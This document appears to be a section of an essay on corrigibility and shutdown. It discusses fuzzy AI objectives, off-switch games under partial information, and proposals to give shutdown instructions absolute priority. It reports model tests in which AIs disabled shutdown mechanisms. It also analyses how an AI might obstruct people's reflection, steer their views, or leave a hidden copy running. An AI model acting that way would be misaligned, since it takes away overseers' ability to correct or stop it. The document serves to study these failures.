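Dai's worry about an AI that wastes resources on values nobody has was part of a larger objection to Armstrong's design. He argued that the waste could be astronomical unless people could shut the AI down before it used up much of the universe's resources. But if they had a way to make it accept shutdown, that mechanism would provide most of the safety. Without one, he expected the AI to hinder people who were trying to settle their own values, because once they had, their values would differ from the AI's and they would want to replace it.

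Armstrong's example of H shows how this might happen. Suppose the AI adds her three views using her own weights, and so scores policy Q at 0.735 and policy R at 0.615. H later thinks carefully about population ethics and settles on average utilitarianism, under which R is best. Under the AI's objective, letting her switch to R would lose 0.12. Unless that objective gives weight to H reaching her own conclusion, the AI has some reason to keep her from thinking the question through, or at least from acting on what she decides.

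Armstrong wasn't aiming for corrigibility and described his design as closer to a low-impact AI. Dai asked whether the fuzzy AI was a temporary measure. Armstrong replied that he was researching several approaches because he didn't know which would work. He added that if this approach had been developed as far as possible and some fuzziness remained, people could accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising their best current guess.

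Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely that guess is to be right. With the earlier scores, a fuzzy AI gets 0.5 for certain, and an AI that maximises a single candidate gets 0.95 if the candidate is right and 0 otherwise. The fuzzy AI does better on average unless the designers are more than 53 per cent sure of their candidate. Armstrong also believed that extra resources add less and less to what people value. If each function's score rose with the square root of the resources spent on it, an even split would achieve 71 per cent of the maximum on each, and the single-candidate AI would do better on average only if the designers were more than 71 per cent sure.

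This is a reasonable defence of accepting some waste, but it doesn't answer Dai's point about obstruction. Diminishing returns would make the AI more likely to resist, because its compromise would now score about 0.67 by its own mixture, while handing control to people who favour one function would still score only 0.4. An AI that had little impact would leave people able to act without it, but this protection would come from limiting its impact, which fuzziness alone doesn't do.

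Designers could instead make the objective depend on whatever H eventually decides. This extrapolation choice would turn a fuzzy objective into an uncertain one and give the AI a reason to let her think. It would also bring back the problem of fully updated deference, and unless the designers had made the learning process uninfluenceable, the AI might try to steer her towards a view that was easy to satisfy.

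### When people and AIs know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI might bypass even a perfectly rational person whose aims it fully shares.

In their example, an AI has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

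| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. She and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she can safely agree on version 2.0.

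Everyone in this example has a precise preference and knows what she wants. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without loss. Otherwise, Garber and colleagues prove, giving the person more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that its scheme avoids this problem whatever each side knows, even if the person sometimes errs. The scheme requires the AI to be truthful, so that it gains nothing by giving the person false reasons to switch it off.

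*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents. It finds that any uncertainty about the payoffs leads an agent to accept oversight from a fully rational person, even when the agent also faces adversaries. But if the agent thinks the person will probably order the worst action, it prefers not to ask, however uncertain it is about the payoffs.

Recent work on assistance games has mostly tried to make them practical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a person who play the same game over many rounds, and lets the person's preference change between rounds. Such an assistant might never finish learning, which would give it a lasting reason to watch what people do. It would still treat each round's preference as exact, so the model doesn't cover fuzzy preferences.

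*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on models in which people choose actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets the actions accordingly. It notes a criticism that such robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions, especially about whether the person is trying to teach. For example, a person who reaches for the off switch in a panic may not be trying to teach the robot anything.

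### Deference without uncertainty

Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over other instructions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every task. If obeying earned a finite bonus of 100, a task worth 101 would outweigh it. With absolute priority, no task can outweigh it, so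 obedience doesn't depend on whether the AI's other aims are exact, uncertain or fuzzy. They admit that this priority would be hard for an AI to learn from data about preferences. Designers would also have to define shutdown. For example, Arbital raises the possibility that an AI could leave a hidden copy running elsewhere, and designers would need to decide whether such an AI had shut down.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's own proposal, which uses incomplete preferences, as a way to make an AI accept shutdown without any uncertainty about its objective. The AI would have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so it would have no reason to sacrifice anything to change the time.

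A similar idea could apply to people's fuzzy preferences. Suppose an AI scores outcomes with two functions. Its compromise scores 0.5 on both, while a shutdown scores 0.8 on one and 0 on the other. If the AI adds the functions, it prefers the compromise. If it keeps them separate and prefers an option only when it scores higher on both, it ranks neither outcome above the other. It then has no reason to resist the shutdown, but no reason to allow it either, and it would still resist if staying on scored higher on both.
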